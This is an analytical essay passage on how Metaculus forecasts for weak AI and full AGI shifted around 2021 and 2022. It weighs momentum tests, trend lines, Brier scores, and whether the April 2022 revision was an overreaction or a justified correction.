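Alexander had noticed a Metaculus forecast about the war in Ukraine that fell almost every day, and wondered why nobody had anticipated the next fall. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested about 1,000 yes-or-no questions for the same pattern by checking whether one day's change predicted the next day's. On most questions a rise was followed by a fall, probably because forecasts with few contributors are noisy. The most popular questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, so a rise of one point predicted a further rise of about a tenth of a point the next day, but this momentum disappeared over two days.

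This is fairly reassuring about Metaculus as a whole, but it doesn't settle the matter for the AGI questions. The test used yes-or-no questions, not questions about dates, and it looked for drift over days, while the AGI medians drifted over months. According to the post, the result also may not hold for every individual question.

Yudkowsky thought the AGI crowd did drift. On 18 April he asked what Metaculus users would say if they had to predict what their own forecast would be in three years. When the forecast date moved about as far again within a month, he claimed this as a successful prediction. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Eli Tyre objected that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

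Another commenter, artifex, made a better objection. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on the full-AGI question would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both soon happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and later March 2038. Large moves are easy to predict in a series this volatile, so Yudkowsky deserved little credit for predicting one. To deserve more, he would have needed to predict which way the median would move on average.

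### Reading the Metaculus series

The best evidence that forecasts moved in a predictable direction is the set of trend lines posted in March 2023 under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The lines, made with code by Rylan Schaeffer, show the forecast date for full AGI moving earlier by about 5.5 years per year overall, and by about 16 years per year from 2022 onwards. If either rate were a dependable trend, forecasters would have had an obvious reason to move their dates much earlier at once.

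The lines weren't dependable, though. Downloading the data again changed the overall rate from 6.5 to 5.5 years per year. One commenter pointed out that the forecasts formed an upside-down V, which a single straight line fits badly. Another thought the data showed one steep step in early 2022 and little change since. These descriptions fit the same points about equally well by eye, but they imply very different later forecasts. The description with little change after early 2022 turned out to be the best. Between the spring of 2023 and October 2026, the full-AGI median moved only eleven months earlier, while a rate of 5.5 years per year would have moved it nineteen years earlier, to a date long past.

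If the turn came around December 2021, as that commenter thought, something other than the four famous systems must have caused it. Someone who replied suggested chain-of-thought prompting, which was beginning to attract attention around then. Gopher is another candidate, since it appeared that month and had already beaten the MMLU forecast of Steinhardt's panel. The weak-AI series also gives some support to an early turn, because its median moved from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 before the April fall began. This evidence is too imprecise to date the turn to a particular month.

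#### What one series can prove

Even a clear drift would not prove that the forecasters were irrational, because careful forecasters sometimes produce one too. Suppose that forecasters who are slow to update are twice as likely as careful ones to produce a series like this one. Someone who initially saw a 40% chance that the crowd was slow to update should then raise that to only 57%.

A better test is whether events the crowd gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, which can only be checked over many questions with known outcomes. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Guy Raveh argued that the AGI forecasts were no more informative than a coin flip. Vasco Grilo replied with Metaculus's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so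 lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus's own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions, six months before the outcome | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| AI questions, one year before | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| All questions, one year before | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |

A year ahead, the community prediction on AI was no better than always predicting 50%, though it did much better on other subjects. A separate prediction that Metaculus calculated from its users' forecasts, shown in the last column, scored far better. So the users seem to have known something about AI that the community prediction didn't reflect. Grilo didn't think the site's AI forecasts should be ignored, and 13 questions are too few to be confident about any of this. Still, people who quoted the community median in April 2022 were quoting the weaker of the two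 predictions.

### Overreaction or correction

The April fall might have been an overreaction to three announcements, or it might have corrected an unwarranted drift during 2021. There is a third possibility, which is that both the drift and the fall were reasonable. The forecaster in the example above would have followed a very similar path if she had started in October 2020:

| Date | What happened in the preceding half-year | Her chance of weak AI by 2033 |
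|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | | 50% |
| April 2021 | Nothing striking | 43% |
| October 2021 | Nothing striking | 37% |
| Start of April 2022 | Nothing striking | 31% |
| Mid-April 2022 | A cluster of striking results | 51% |

She ends up roughly where she began, as the crowd did, without making a mistake at any stage. Other numbers would produce a different path, so the example shows only that a sensible person could have moved back and forth by that much.

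But AI research also made notable progress in 2021. OpenAI announced the first DALL-E in January, and Gopher appeared in December. The commenter who noticed the upside-down V remembered plenty of important research that year supporting the case for scaling. If that is right, forecasters had little reason to move weak AI from 2033 to 2047, and the correct forecast at the start of April 2022 was still close to 2033. Any real evidence from Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 should then have moved the forecast earlier than 2033. A likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would raise a 50% chance by 2033 to 60%. On this view, the crowd had not moved far enough by 21 April, and its June forecast of January 2029 was easier to defend than its April forecast.

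But the date of 2033 may itself have been an overreaction to GPT-3. In that case, the forecast moved much earlier after a famous language model, slowly moved later as the excitement wore off, and moved earlier again after the next famous models. However, so few people had contributed to the first readings that the arrival of new forecasters may explain the first drop better than GPT-3 does.

If forecasters overreacted in April, their dates should have moved later again over the following months. The weak-AI median didn't, standing at 2029 in early July and 2028 at the end of October, before ChatGPT was released. The full-AGI median did move later, at least for a while. It had fallen 21 years, from mid-2057 to June 2036, and by September it had risen by seven, a third of the fall. The evidence for an overreaction is therefore stronger on the full-AGI question, while the weak-AI forecasts fit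 better with a justified correction to earlier dates. One would also expect an overreaction on the full-AGI question because its tests include assembling a model car, and none of the three April papers offered much evidence about that.

### A justified forecast and a correct one

Whether a forecast revision in 2022 was well reasoned doesn't depend on whether it turned out to be right. In the same way, betting at even odds that a die won't show a six is a good bet even if a six comes up.

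Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were successful, but their success proves little. Astral Codex Ten calls them an impressive achievement because they more or less anticipated the enormous data centres of recent years. But in August 2022 Cotra described these forecasts, along with her forecast of algorithmic progress, as simple trend lines to which she hadn't given much thought. She had used much the same method for all three, yet the trends in spending and chip prices continued, while her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low.

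David Johnston's forecast, by contrast, may end up looking wrong even though his reason for it was sound. After Gato, he moved his median for weak AI to 2026. He had doubted that anyone would build one system that could both talk and play games, and DeepMind had just built one. The question was still open in October 2026, but a median of 2026 leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so the year ending without an answer would not show that his revision was unjustified.

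Outcomes give some evidence about which forecast was better, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. Around 8 April 2022, the crowd gave about a 25% chance that the weak-AI question would resolve within seven years, or 3.6 percentage points a year. By 21 April, it gave a 50% chance of resolution within just under ten years, or about 5 points a year. If each forecast was spread evenly over its period, resolution in 2027 would favour the 21 April forecast by a ratio of only 1.4. Even if that result seemed to vindicate the people who moved their dates, it would leave mostly open whether they were right to do so.

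Cotra had warned that she had hardly studied algorithmic progress, so readers in 2022 could have seen this flaw in her forecast without the later measurements. A reader who took the warning seriously in April 2022 had good reason to put more probability on both early and late dates, even before looking at any of the new models.
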